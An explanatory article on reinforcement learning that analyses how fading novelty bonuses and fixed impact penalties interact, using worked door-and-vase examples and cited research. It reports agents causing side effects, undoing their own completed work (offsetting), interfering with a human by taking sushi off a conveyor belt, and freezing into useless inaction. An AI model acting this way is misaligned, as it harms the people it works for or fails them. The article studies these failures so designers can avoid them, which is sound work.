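# Weighting fading novelty bonuses against fixed impact penalties: when a learning agent freezes and when it does damage

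## What are novelty bonuses and impact penalties?

In reinforcement learning, a novelty bonus is extra reward an agent receives for reaching a state it has rarely or never visited. An impact penalty is a deduction from the agent's reward, in proportion to how much an action changes the environment or what the agent can still achieve in it. The two come from different lines of research. Novelty bonuses address rewards that arrive too rarely for an agent to learn from them, while impact penalties address rewards that leave out things the designer cares about. Many tasks have both problems, and an agent given both corrections may be rewarded and penalized for the same action.

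### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the *state* of its environment (in a maze, for example, the layout and its own position), chooses an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Training usually runs in *episodes*, which end when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of steps. The environment then resets.

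Researchers who study side effects give the agent a special action, the *no-op*, which is to do nothing for one step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

### Paying for the unfamiliar

Trial and error works well when rewards are frequent. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms and deadly obstacles, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. Until an agent finds a reward, it has no way to tell a good policy from a bad one. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) trained a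 standard agent on a set of hard maze tasks using only the task reward, and it learned nothing in any of them.

The usual remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which it can find almost anywhere. In a small environment, the training program can count visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count rises. Counting doesn't work when the agent sees a screen full of pixels, because almost no exact image occurs twice. Burda and colleagues avoided this problem by using two neural networks. One is random and never changes, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on images the agent has seen. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar images than for images like those it was trained on, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. An agent with this bonus and no task reward consistently found more than half the rooms on the first level of Montezuma's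 Revenge. With both, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

A *bonus coefficient*, β, sets how much novelty counts. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a paper on exploration in noisy environments, gives the standard form, in which total reward equals task reward plus β times the bonus. Adding the bonus changes the problem the agent is solving. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a persistent bonus can pull the final policy away from the best one for the task. They therefore want the bonus to be large early in training and zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

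### Charging for change

An impact penalty is meant to make up for an incomplete reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight route is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. A designer who had thought of the vase could subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

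Krakovna, in *AI Safety* (2018), defines a *side effect* as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, since the surroundings an agent disturbs may already reflect what people want. This is the argument for penalizing the agent for change in general, instead of listing each side effect to avoid. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds that designers often notice and correct a bad reward only after seeing the behaviour it produces, which is too late if a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine.

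A general penalty for change is a problem because most useful work changes something. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples. In one, the agent must get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the other, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Both breakages are irreversible. A strict rule against making it impossible to return to the starting state would save the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making one.

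A penalty is more flexible than a rule because the agent can accept it when the reward is large enough. In an invented example, the shortcut through the vase is worth 2 units of reward, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs scores 1 on the impact measure. The penalty is this score multiplied by the *penalty coefficient*, λ. If λ is between 2 and 50, the agent walks round the vase and breaks the eggs. Below 2 it breaks the vase as well, and above 50 it never starts cooking. The penalty is the same for the eggs and the vase, so the agent distinguishes between them only because the omelette earns a lot of reward and the shortcut earns very little.

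The penalty at each step is λ times d(s; s′), where s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, and d is a *deviation measure*, a formula for how far apart the two are. Krakovna and colleagues separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure to trace particular kinds of bad behaviour to one or the other. The literature still takes this approach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes side-effect methods as setting a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action, and penalising departures from it.

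Three baselines are common. The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began. With this baseline, the agent is also penalized for changes that people or natural processes cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds (simple environments laid out on a grid), agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry human could eat it.

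The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the episode began. It prevents the interference but can produce *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step.

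Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its latest action with a no-op. Under this baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for each action once, when it happens, and none for a no-op. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the baseline for these two properties. An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, but that does not make inaction safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing.

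The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it ignores the magnitude of the damage. Breaking one vase makes return impossible, so the penalty reaches its maximum, and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to it. Two other measures grow with the damage. *Relative reachability* is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, and *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

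The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized by the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. No value of the penalty weight λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value leaves the risk of toxic waste.

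### Both terms in one reward

Putting the two corrections together gives a total reward with three parts: the task reward, plus β times the novelty bonus, minus λ times the impact. In symbols, for time step t,

R_t = r_t + β · b_t − λ · d_t

where r is the task reward, b the novelty bonus and d the deviation from the baseline. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for the penalty coefficient, which is λ here.)

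A designer can easily want both a novelty bonus and an impact penalty. The simplest reward to write is given only when the job is finished. The agent rarely receives it, so it needs help to find it, and the reward does not depend on what happens to the rest of the room. Exploration also increases the risk of damage. Amodei and colleagues describe exploring as taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well, and they suspect that exploring coherently over long periods could do more harm than moving at random.

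Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in their own agent. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping in between laser gates. They suggest, tentatively, that dangerous states are hard to get into and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus for them high. In an Atari game the agent loses a life or two, but a robot that behaved this way could do real damage, which is a good argument for an impact penalty.

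Novelty bonuses and impact penalties can conflict because an agent often reaches an unfamiliar state by changing something. In Montezuma's Revenge, some rooms are behind locked doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The bonus rewards the agent for seeing the room behind the door, while a penalty on irreversible change would subtract reward for the lost key.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel went further and designed a bonus that rewards impact directly. Their agent receives a larger bonus the more an action changes its learned representation of the state, but the bonus shrinks for states it keeps returning to within an episode. In one of their mazes, the mean bonus was 0.0490 for opening a door, 0.0181 for moving forward and 0.0071 for turning. This bonus is close to an impact penalty with the sign reversed. They suggested that future work should look for ways to distinguish desirable from undesirable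 impact.

How much the novelty bonus and the impact penalty conflict depends on the bonus, the environment and the deviation measure. In the same maze, the prediction-error bonus of Burda and colleagues was almost as large for turning (0.0031) as for opening a door (0.0032). A measure that counts only irreversible changes gives no penalty for opening a door that the agent can close again. An agent can also receive a novelty bonus for walking down an empty corridor without disturbing anything. The hard cases are those where reaching the task reward requires a penalized change, as with the omelette, and the agent has to make that change before it knows what lies beyond.

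The agent can fail through *paralysis* or *recklessness*. A paralyzed agent settles on doing nothing, or nothing useful, because every useful action has a lower net reward than a no-op. Even a small penalty can cause this. When Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, put a small, avoidable penalty on exploratory moves, every type of agent they trained without a bonus stopped making progress. A reckless agent takes damaging actions because their reward exceeds the penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe both failures in environments that react strongly to the agent's actions, where all but small values of λ stop the agent from acting, and the small values may let side effects through.

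Lindner and colleagues weighed the penalty against a specified reward that stays the same throughout training. A novelty bonus adds another reward, whose size changes as the agent learns. This bonus may be the only thing that makes a penalized first step worth taking, or it may be the reason the agent breaks the vase.

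## Why does the bonus fade, and does the penalty stay fixed?

A novelty bonus fades because each visit makes a state more familiar, even if the designer never changes β. The rate depends on how the training program measures familiarity, and some bonuses hardly fade at all. The penalty coefficient λ does not fade with visits, but it multiplies an impact score that the agent often has to learn from experience, so the penalty can change too.

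### Counting visits

A standard count-based bonus pays 1/√(n+1) for a state the agent has already visited n times.

| Earlier visits (n) | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.10 |

The bonus for a state halves after three visits but takes 99 to fall to a tenth. It never reaches zero, so the total the agent collects keeps growing. Ten thousand visits to one state earn just under 200 units, or about 0.02 per visit. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove for a small example environment that, whatever the agent does, its total bonus grows without limit and its average bonus per step falls toward zero.

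A designer could make the bonus fade faster by setting it to 1/(n+1), which gives 0.01 at n = 99. However, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at a multiple of 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behavior on all but a limited number of steps. Bonuses that shrink as 1/√n do have guarantees of this kind. A designer could also change the speed by adding more or less than 1 to the count at each visit, as *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) does.

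For images, where exact counts fail, one substitute is the *pseudo-count*. It relies on a density model, a program that learns to assign a probability to each observation. Let p be the probability the model gives an image now, and p′ the probability it would give after training on that image once more. If the model were a plain tally, with N sightings of this image among M observations, p would be N/M and p′ would be (N+1)/(M+1). Solving for N gives

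N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

The formula also works when the model is not a tally. One more look at a familiar image barely changes the model, so p′ − p is small and the pseudo-count is large. Viteri and colleagues use a predictor that chooses among four labels and adds one to each label's count. If a label has appeared 24 times in 96 observations, its probability is 25/100, and one more sighting would raise it to 26/101. The pseudo-count is exactly 25, and the bonus is 1/√25, or 0.20, as in the table. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) states that, under certain assumptions, pseudo-counts grow roughly in line with real counts, so the bonus fades at about the same rate as it would with real counts.

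Density models are awkward to use for estimating counts, partly because the method requires exactly one update per visit. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate counts without them. Each time the agent sees a state, the program flips a set of coins, scores each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the scores from the state. The network cannot predict random flips, so its best output is their average. The average of n flips has an expected square of 1/n, so the size of the network's output gives an estimate of the count. In two small image-based environments, this method recovered the true counts, but the older pseudo-count methods did not.

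### Prediction error

Random network distillation, the prediction-error method of Burda and colleagues, does not use counts. They checked on images of handwritten digits that its error tracks familiarity. They trained the predictor network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant. The more examples of the other digit the network had trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

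Lobel and colleagues note that it is unclear how fast this bonus falls with visits, because that depends on how the network learns, so there is no equivalent of the table above. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) tracked several bonuses through training and found that those based on learned models, including random network distillation, decayed quickly, while a count-based bonus decayed less. The paper's own method periodically resets its counts, and its bonus rose as the agent learned to interact with more things.

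### Bonuses that start again each episode

The bonuses described so far are mostly *lifelong*, meaning that they measure familiarity over all of training. An *episodic* bonus measures it only within the current episode. If an agent visits the same 20 rooms once per episode, an episodic bonus of 1 for the first visit to each room totals 20 in every episode. A lifelong count bonus also totals 20 in the first episode, but only 0.2 in the ten-thousandth.

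Fading is sometimes what makes a novelty bonus work. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) gives the example of several long corridors, only one of which ends in a reward. If an episode is just long enough to explore one corridor, an episodic bonus is the same for all of them, so the agent has no reason to try a different one next time. A lifelong bonus runs out in the first corridor, so the agent moves on to another. On a task of this type, the agent's average reward was 0.96 with the lifelong bonus and 0.10 with the episodic bonus.

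Henaff and colleagues tested lifelong and episodic bonuses for unfamiliar positions in a task with several rooms and deadly lava walls. On a single map, the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 and the episodic one 0.83. With a new map every episode, the lifelong bonus scored 0.00 and the episodic one 0.87. The lifelong bonus failed because visits to the top-left corner of old maps, for example, had used up the bonus for the top-left corner of a new one. When they counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 even with new maps, since a message about a door means much the same on any map.

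Many methods combine episodic and lifelong bonuses, so you can't reliably tell from a bonus's label whether it fades. Malegaonkar and colleagues class the NovelD bonus as episodic because the agent receives it only on its first visit to a state in each episode. But the size of the bonus depends on lifelong prediction error, so it shrinks over training. *Never Give Up* (2020) multiplies an episodic bonus by a lifelong factor whose effect disappears over time, leaving only the episodic bonus.

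Henaff and colleagues plotted both parts of a combined bonus on four tasks. The lifelong part started high, dropped fast and then declined more slowly. The episodic part fell at first, probably because the network that describes states was still settling, and then rose as the agent got better at collecting it. It fell again once the agent found the task reward and explored less. An episodic bonus stays available throughout training, but how much of it the agent collects depends on the policy.

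### Dividing by a running average

Most implementations rescale the bonus before adding it to the reward. Burda and colleagues divide theirs by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, because the raw error varies so much between environments and between stages of training. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) uses the same scheme to counter the change in the bonus during training. In the *RLeXplore* (2024) experiments, agents with almost every type of bonus failed to explore without some form of normalization.

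Rescaling can undo the fading. Suppose the bonus early in training is 0.8 for an unfamiliar room and 0.2 for a familiar one, and later it is 0.08 and 0.02 for the same two kinds of room. The standard deviation has also dropped to a tenth, so dividing by it gives the same results as before. Familiar rooms still get a smaller bonus than unfamiliar ones, but the general level of the bonus no longer falls.

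How much the bonus still fades after the division depends on how far back the running estimate averages. If it averages over all of training, the large early values keep the divisor high, and the divided bonus still declines. *DEIR* (2023) gives the old estimate a weight of 0.9 at each update. After 44 updates, earlier values count for less than 1% of the estimate, so the divisor closely tracks the raw bonus as it falls.

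In *Venture*, Yardımcı (2026) rewards a robot policy only for novelty above the recent average, measured in units of the recent standard deviation. Some observations are always above average, so the bonus does not die out as the predictor learns. Yardımcı set β so that the novelty in an average episode would be worth 0.10 of a successful task, then replayed 900 stored episodes in 205 rounds while the predictor trained on them. The bonus dropped to between 0.04 and 0.05 in the next four rounds, then recovered to between 0.08 and 0.09 and stayed there. Because the episodes were stored, the policy could not respond to the bonus, so live training might look different. The starting values of the running statistics also mattered a great deal. When they started at a mean of zero and a variance of one instead of values from the first batch, the novelty in an episode came to be worth more than two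 successes.

### Noise that never becomes familiar

Prediction error has causes other than inexperience. Burda and colleagues list randomness in the thing predicted, a model too limited to fit it, and training that fails to find the best fit. More experience does not remove randomness, so if the bonus is the error in predicting the next image, an agent in front of a television showing static can collect it forever.

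Viteri and colleagues constructed a case where the agent even knows the noise's probabilities from the start. It can keep a display running that shows a random color at each step. A reward for surprise, defined as minus the base-2 logarithm of the outcome's probability, is one bit for each draw between two equally likely colors, even after a million draws. With this reward, the best policy is always to keep the display on and skip the one action that would reveal something unknown about the environment.

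A count-based bonus on the same display does fade, because there are only four possible observations. Random network distillation reduces the problem of noise by having the predictor match a fixed function of the current image, which leaves nothing random to predict. It is still sensitive to noise in the effects of the agent's actions. In experiments by Lobel and colleagues, its performance fell faster than that of their coin-flip method as they added such noise. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain, which reward the agent for what it learns about the environment's rules, go to zero as the agent becomes certain of those rules.

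### States the agent has never visited

A count-based bonus fades only for states the agent has visited. For an unvisited state it is 1 at every stage of training, so late in training the agent still gets the full bonus for new states but almost none for familiar ones. If a penalty has kept the agent from breaking the vase, the room with a broken vase is one of those new states. Normalization increases the difference, because it divides the full bonus by a standard deviation that has shrunk.

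The agent cannot respond to a bonus it knows nothing about, though. Yang, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) point out in *KEA* that novelty bonuses mostly send an agent back to known states that still have large bonuses, and that it reaches new ones from there largely by chance. A learned bonus may also be below its full value on the first visit, because a pseudo-count can be above zero for a new state that resembles familiar ones. Lobel and colleagues found that, without correction, their network tends to give a bonus close to zero for states very different from its training data, the opposite of what they wanted. They fixed this by adding the output of a second, random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1.

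### The bonus that stays in the learned values

An agent usually chooses actions by their *action values*, which are learned estimates of the total reward that will follow each action, rather than by the current bonus. These estimates include bonuses from earlier in training. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, argue that these old bonuses make agents explore too much and can leave them moving back and forth between neighboring states.

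In the simplest algorithms, each update moves the action value a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest evidence. Morere and Ramos used a fraction of 0.1. At that rate, if an action value includes one unit of bonus and the bonus suddenly drops to zero, 0.35 of a unit remains after ten updates, and it takes 22 updates to get below 0.1. If the agent stores its values in a table, it updates an action's value only when it takes that action again. The values of earlier actions that led to it also include a share of the old bonus, and need their own updates.

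Morere and Ramos compared this arrangement with one that learns two sets of values, one from the task reward and one from the bonus, and adds them only when choosing an action. In a gridworld with a cliff, they set the bonus weight to zero after 30 episodes. The agent with two sets of values kept performing well, while the return of the agent with a single set fell sharply. They also stopped all learning at that point, so the single-set agent could not correct its values. Their bonus was unusual too, giving 0 for a first visit and −1 for each repeat, so that agent's values still included penalties for past repeat visits.

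In a second task, a simulated taxi earned 1 for delivering a passenger and lost 0.1 for each pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. Exploration stopped once the agent had passed five test episodes in a row. Afterwards, the average return was 0.08 when the agent kept separate values for the reward and the bonus, and −33.26 when it combined them, a loss equal to the penalty for more than 300 wrong pick-ups. Separate values let a designer switch the bonus off at once, but they don't remove the lag while the bonus is fading by itself, because the values learned from the bonus are out of date in the same way.

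### Is the penalty really fixed?

The usual claim that the penalty stays fixed would be right if the agent had a correct impact measure from the start. Breaking the same vase from the same state would then incur the same penalty in the first episode and the last, because an impact measure has no term for familiarity. But measures such as relative reachability depend on which states the agent can reach from its current state, and an agent new to its environment doesn't know which states those are.

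Krakovna and colleagues had their agent build a table of reachability as it moved. Without discounting for distance, the entry R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. The table starts with each state reachable only from itself. After each move, the program fills in all the routes that the move completes. The researchers did not report how this affects the penalty early in training, but the effect follows from their formulas.

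The simpler measure, *unreachability*, is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the new state and s′ the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, s′ is the state the agent has just left, provided nothing else in the environment moves. When the agent first steps from one square to the next, the table has no route back, so unreachability is 1, its maximum. Every new move is therefore scored as irreversible, just like breaking a vase, while a no-op still gets no penalty. When the agent steps back, the program records the return route, and the penalty for repeating the original move drops to zero. For harmless moves, this penalty fades with experience, much as the bonus does.

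Relative reachability is here the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but not from the new state. Imagine an environment with 100 states, 50 with a vase intact and 50 with it broken. An agent that knew the whole map would get a score of 0.50 for breaking the vase, because half the states would be lost. On its first move, the learning agent knows of only one state it could lose, the one it has just left, so the score is 0.01. (This assumes an average over all 100 states. If the program averaged only over states seen so far, the first move would score 0.50.)

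The score for a first-time action rises as the agent maps more of its environment. In the table below, the agent knows how to travel between all the states it has seen, and every row except the last shows an action it has never tried.

| States seen | Unreachability: harmless step | Unreachability: breaking the vase | Relative reachability: harmless step | Relative reachability: breaking the vase |
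|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 49 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| All 100, every route known | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Until the agent has found a way back from a harmless step, neither measure distinguishes that step from breaking a vase. Relative reachability penalizes both very little at the start of training, then increasingly penalizes steps into unknown territory, which earn the largest novelty bonuses. The penalty for breaking the vase grows fifty-fold over training, although its weight λ stays the same.

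These effects probably did little harm in the original experiments. Krakovna and colleagues' agent began by acting entirely at random, and they reduced the share of random actions to zero over 9,000 episodes, so it kept moving and filling in the table whatever the penalty. They then chose λ by performance in the last 100 of 10,000 episodes. A high early penalty could still stop an agent that relied on a novelty bonus, rather than random actions, to get it moving.

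Attainable utility preservation has a similar weakness at the start. If the agent's estimates of how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals all start at zero, which is a common choice for learned values, the difference between any two states is also zero. The agent can then break the vase without penalty early in training, when the novelty bonus is highest. The penalty grows as the agent learns the values, though not always smoothly. If the agent has learned that one square is useful for some goal but has not yet updated the square next to it, a step between them counts as a large change.

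## When does one coefficient freeze the agent, and when does it permit damage?

Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) observe in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that when an agent has to reach a target without hitting anything, a low collision penalty can make it reckless, while a high one can discourage it from exploring. In one of their mazes, the agent earns 10 for reaching the target and loses 10 for hitting the boundary or falling into a hole. At every step it also loses 0.01, plus 0.01 times its distance from the target. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that stands still at a distance of 1 for the whole episode loses 2.

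These numbers determine how skilled the agent must be before it should set off. If it reaches the target with probability p and otherwise crashes, its expected return is about 20p − 10, ignoring the small losses on the way. That is better than the −2 for standing still only if p is above 0.4. With a crash penalty of 100, p would have to be above 0.89, which is unlikely for an untrained agent. With a penalty of only 1, crashing immediately would be better than standing still. Pham and colleagues avoided the choice by training a second network to rule out actions that lead to failure.

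Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) reports that a navigation agent without an exploration bonus learned to spin in place to avoid collisions. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the trade-off in terms of fear, where too much makes a car overly cautious and too little exposes it to catastrophic failure.

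Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the same dilemma for impact penalties in their review *Low-impact agency*. In principle, a designer can start with a very high coefficient and lower it until the agent completes its task. Naiff and Goel warn that the range of coefficients that make the agent both safe and effective may be hard to find and may be unstable. A fading novelty bonus could make the range unstable, because the range can shrink as the bonus fades, even if the coefficient stays fixed.

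### A door and a vase

In this invented example, an agent can do nothing, open a door or break a vase at each choice. Opening the door has an impact of 0.1, and breaking the vase has an impact of 1. After each choice the room resets, with the door shut and the vase whole. The bonus is the count-based one that Viteri and colleagues use, 1/√(n+1), where n is the number of times the agent has already taken the same action. The bonus coefficient β is 1, and doing nothing has no bonus or penalty.

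The agent has not found any task reward yet. It knows what each act is worth and takes the best one, without looking further ahead. The net rewards are

door: 1/√(n+1) − 0.1λ

vase: 1/√(n+1) − λ

with a separate n for each act.

The bonus for breaking the vase stays at 1 until the agent breaks it, so the agent never breaks the vase only if λ is above 1. The bonus for opening the door falls each time the agent opens it. On the m-th opening, n is m − 1 and the bonus is 1/√m, so the agent opens the door only if 0.1λ is less than 1/√m, which means λ must be below 10/√m.

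| Opening of the door (m) | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 10 |
| 4th | 1 | 5 |
| 25th | 1 | 2 |
| 81st | 1 | 1.11 |
| 100th | 1 | 1 (no value works) |

A coefficient of 3 seems well within the workable range at first, but by the twelfth opening it is too high and the agent stops using the door. From the hundredth opening on, no fixed coefficient can both protect the vase and keep the agent using the door.

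For a harmful act with impact H and a harmless one with impact h, the coefficient must lie between β/H and β/(h√m). Such a coefficient exists only if H/h is greater than √m. For the door to stay worth opening ten thousand times, the vase's impact score would have to be more than 100 times the door's.

The bonus coefficient β does not appear in this condition because doubling it doubles both limits of the workable range, leaving their ratio unchanged. The units of the impact measure don't matter either, because doubling every impact score halves both limits. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports this inverse relationship in an experiment where an agent had to spread its visits over a grid with holes. When each fall into a hole counted for less in the penalty, the researchers needed a larger penalty coefficient to get similar results.

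The factor √m comes from the bonus formula. With a bonus of 1/(n+1), the factor would be m, and the range would close on the tenth opening instead of the hundredth. With an episodic bonus that is the same in every episode, any difference in impact would be enough to keep the range open.

The coefficient has no upper limit if the impact measure counts only irreversible changes and the agent can close the door again. It has one only when a useful act itself adds to the impact score, as breaking eggs for an omelette does, or when the measure also penalizes harmless changes.

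### When every bonus fades together

If the bonus for every act falls at the same rate, regardless of what the agent has done, the agent is likely to do damage early in training, when the bonus is large, and to freeze later, when it is small.

Suppose the bonus starts at 1 for both the door and the vase and falls by 0.001 with each choice, and λ is 0.5. In a room with both objects, the agent chooses the door over the vase because the bonus is the same and the penalty is a tenth as large. In a room with only a vase, the agent breaks it during roughly the first 500 choices. After about 950 choices, the bonus is below 0.05 and the agent no longer opens doors either. The agent behaves as the designer intended only between those two points, when it opens doors but leaves vases intact.

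*Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) reduces its bonus over training in this way and shows how sensitive learning can be to the decay setting. In a maze of twelve rooms, with a setting of one in a million, the bonus became very small before the agent found any goal, and the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful. With half that setting, the bonus was still large enough late in training to distract the agent from the task reward. The experiment had no impact penalty, so when the bonus faded too early, the agent had no incentive either to act or to stay still.

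*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) similarly observes that in small environments, once novelty has vanished everywhere, the agent has no incentive to do anything. Adding even a tiny penalty then makes doing nothing the best choice.

Mountain Car, a standard test problem, has a penalty of this kind. A car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and using the motor reduces its reward. In *PC-MLP* (2021), a bonus coefficient of 1 was too small for this task. The car stayed near its starting position and used the motor less, and the researchers suspect that the motor penalty outweighed the bonus. In tasks with frequent rewards, the same coefficient was too large and made the agent neglect the task.

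A bonus that fades quickly is not necessarily a problem. In Mountain Car, the average bonus fell to almost zero within a few rounds of training, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent had finished exploring. If the agent has found the task reward by then, it has another reason to act. It risks freezing late in training mainly when the bonus fades before it finds that reward.

### When only the door becomes familiar

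With a count-based bonus, damage can come late, because the bonus for opening the door shrinks each time the agent opens it, while the bonus for breaking the vase stays the same. In the original example with λ = 0.8, opening the door is worth 0.92 at first and breaking the vase is worth 0.20, so the agent opens the door. It keeps doing so through the twelfth choice, when the door is still worth 0.209. On the thirteenth, the door is worth only 0.197, so the agent breaks the vase.

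The table gives the full course of events for several coefficients.

| λ | First breaks the vase | Total vases broken | Door openings before the agent stops acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2nd choice | 11 | 1,111 |
| 0.8 | 13th choice | 1 | 156 |
| 1.2 | Never | 0 | 69 |
| 3 | Never | 0 | 11 |
| 12 | Never | 0 | 0 |

The agent ends up doing nothing in every row, because there is no task reward to replace the fading bonus. A lower coefficient would give it more time to find a task reward if there were one, but it also lets the agent break some vases. With λ = 0.8, the agent breaks a vase on the 13th choice and freezes from the 158th.

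A short test can miss damage that a coefficient permits later. With λ = 0.95, the agent breaks its first vase on the 48th choice, so a designer who watched only 40 choices would conclude that the coefficient was high enough. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make two criticisms of fixed penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Designers cannot work out before training which coefficient will produce the level of safety they want, and a coefficient that produces a safe final policy may still allow unsafe behavior during training. They therefore recommend stating safety requirements as separate constraints.

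With λ = 0.8, the agent breaks only one vase, because the second would earn a bonus of 0.71, which is less than the penalty. This assumes that all broken vases count as the same for the bonus. If every vase looked different enough to count as new, breaking each one would earn a net 0.20, and from the thirteenth choice on the agent would break one every time.

Rescaling the bonus can cause late damage even with λ = 1.2. If the training program divides all bonuses by the current bonus for the door, the door's bonus is always 1 and its net reward is always 0.88. The vase's bonus starts at 1 and grows to √m by the m-th choice. On the fifth choice it is 2.24, which leaves 1.04 after the penalty, more than the door's 0.88, so the agent breaks the vase. The condition H/h > √m is the same as before, but the range now closes because the lower limit rises to 10, whereas before the upper limit fell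 to 1.

### When the impact model is untrained

So far the agent has known the true impact of each act. Suppose instead that it has to learn impact from experience, and its untrained impact model gives every move a score of 1, as happens when the agent has not yet learned that it can undo a move. With λ = 1.2, opening the door appears to be worth 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so the agent does nothing. It learns nothing about doors this way, so it makes the same choice every time after that. If it had opened the door once, it would have found that the true value was 0.88.

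No fixed coefficient λ solves this problem, because the agent takes its first step only if λ is below 1 but avoids the vase only if λ is above 1. Its behavior depends on the ratio between the impacts its own model estimates. That ratio is 1 at the start, so no range of λ works even for the first opening.

Psychologists and economists know a milder form of this problem as the *hot stove effect*. Learners tend to avoid options that seem bad, so they get little evidence to correct estimates that are too low. Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect appears even if the learner keeps sampling bad-looking options, but less often. In his example, the learner takes two samples from an option whose payoffs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It takes ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The final estimate averages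 −0.141 and is negative for about 59% of learners. Enough further samples would remove the bias, but the frozen agent takes no samples.

A model that underestimates impact does get corrected when the agent causes damage the model didn't predict. If the untrained model gives every move an impact score of 0, the door and the vase both appear to be worth 1. If the agent opens the door first, the door's bonus falls and the vase looks better. The agent therefore breaks the vase by its second choice at the latest, learns the true impact and, with λ = 1.2, never does it again.

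To escape the freeze, the agent needs data or an incentive from somewhere else. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that plans for the worst case among the world models it considers. Pessimism discourages exploration, so they let the agent defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

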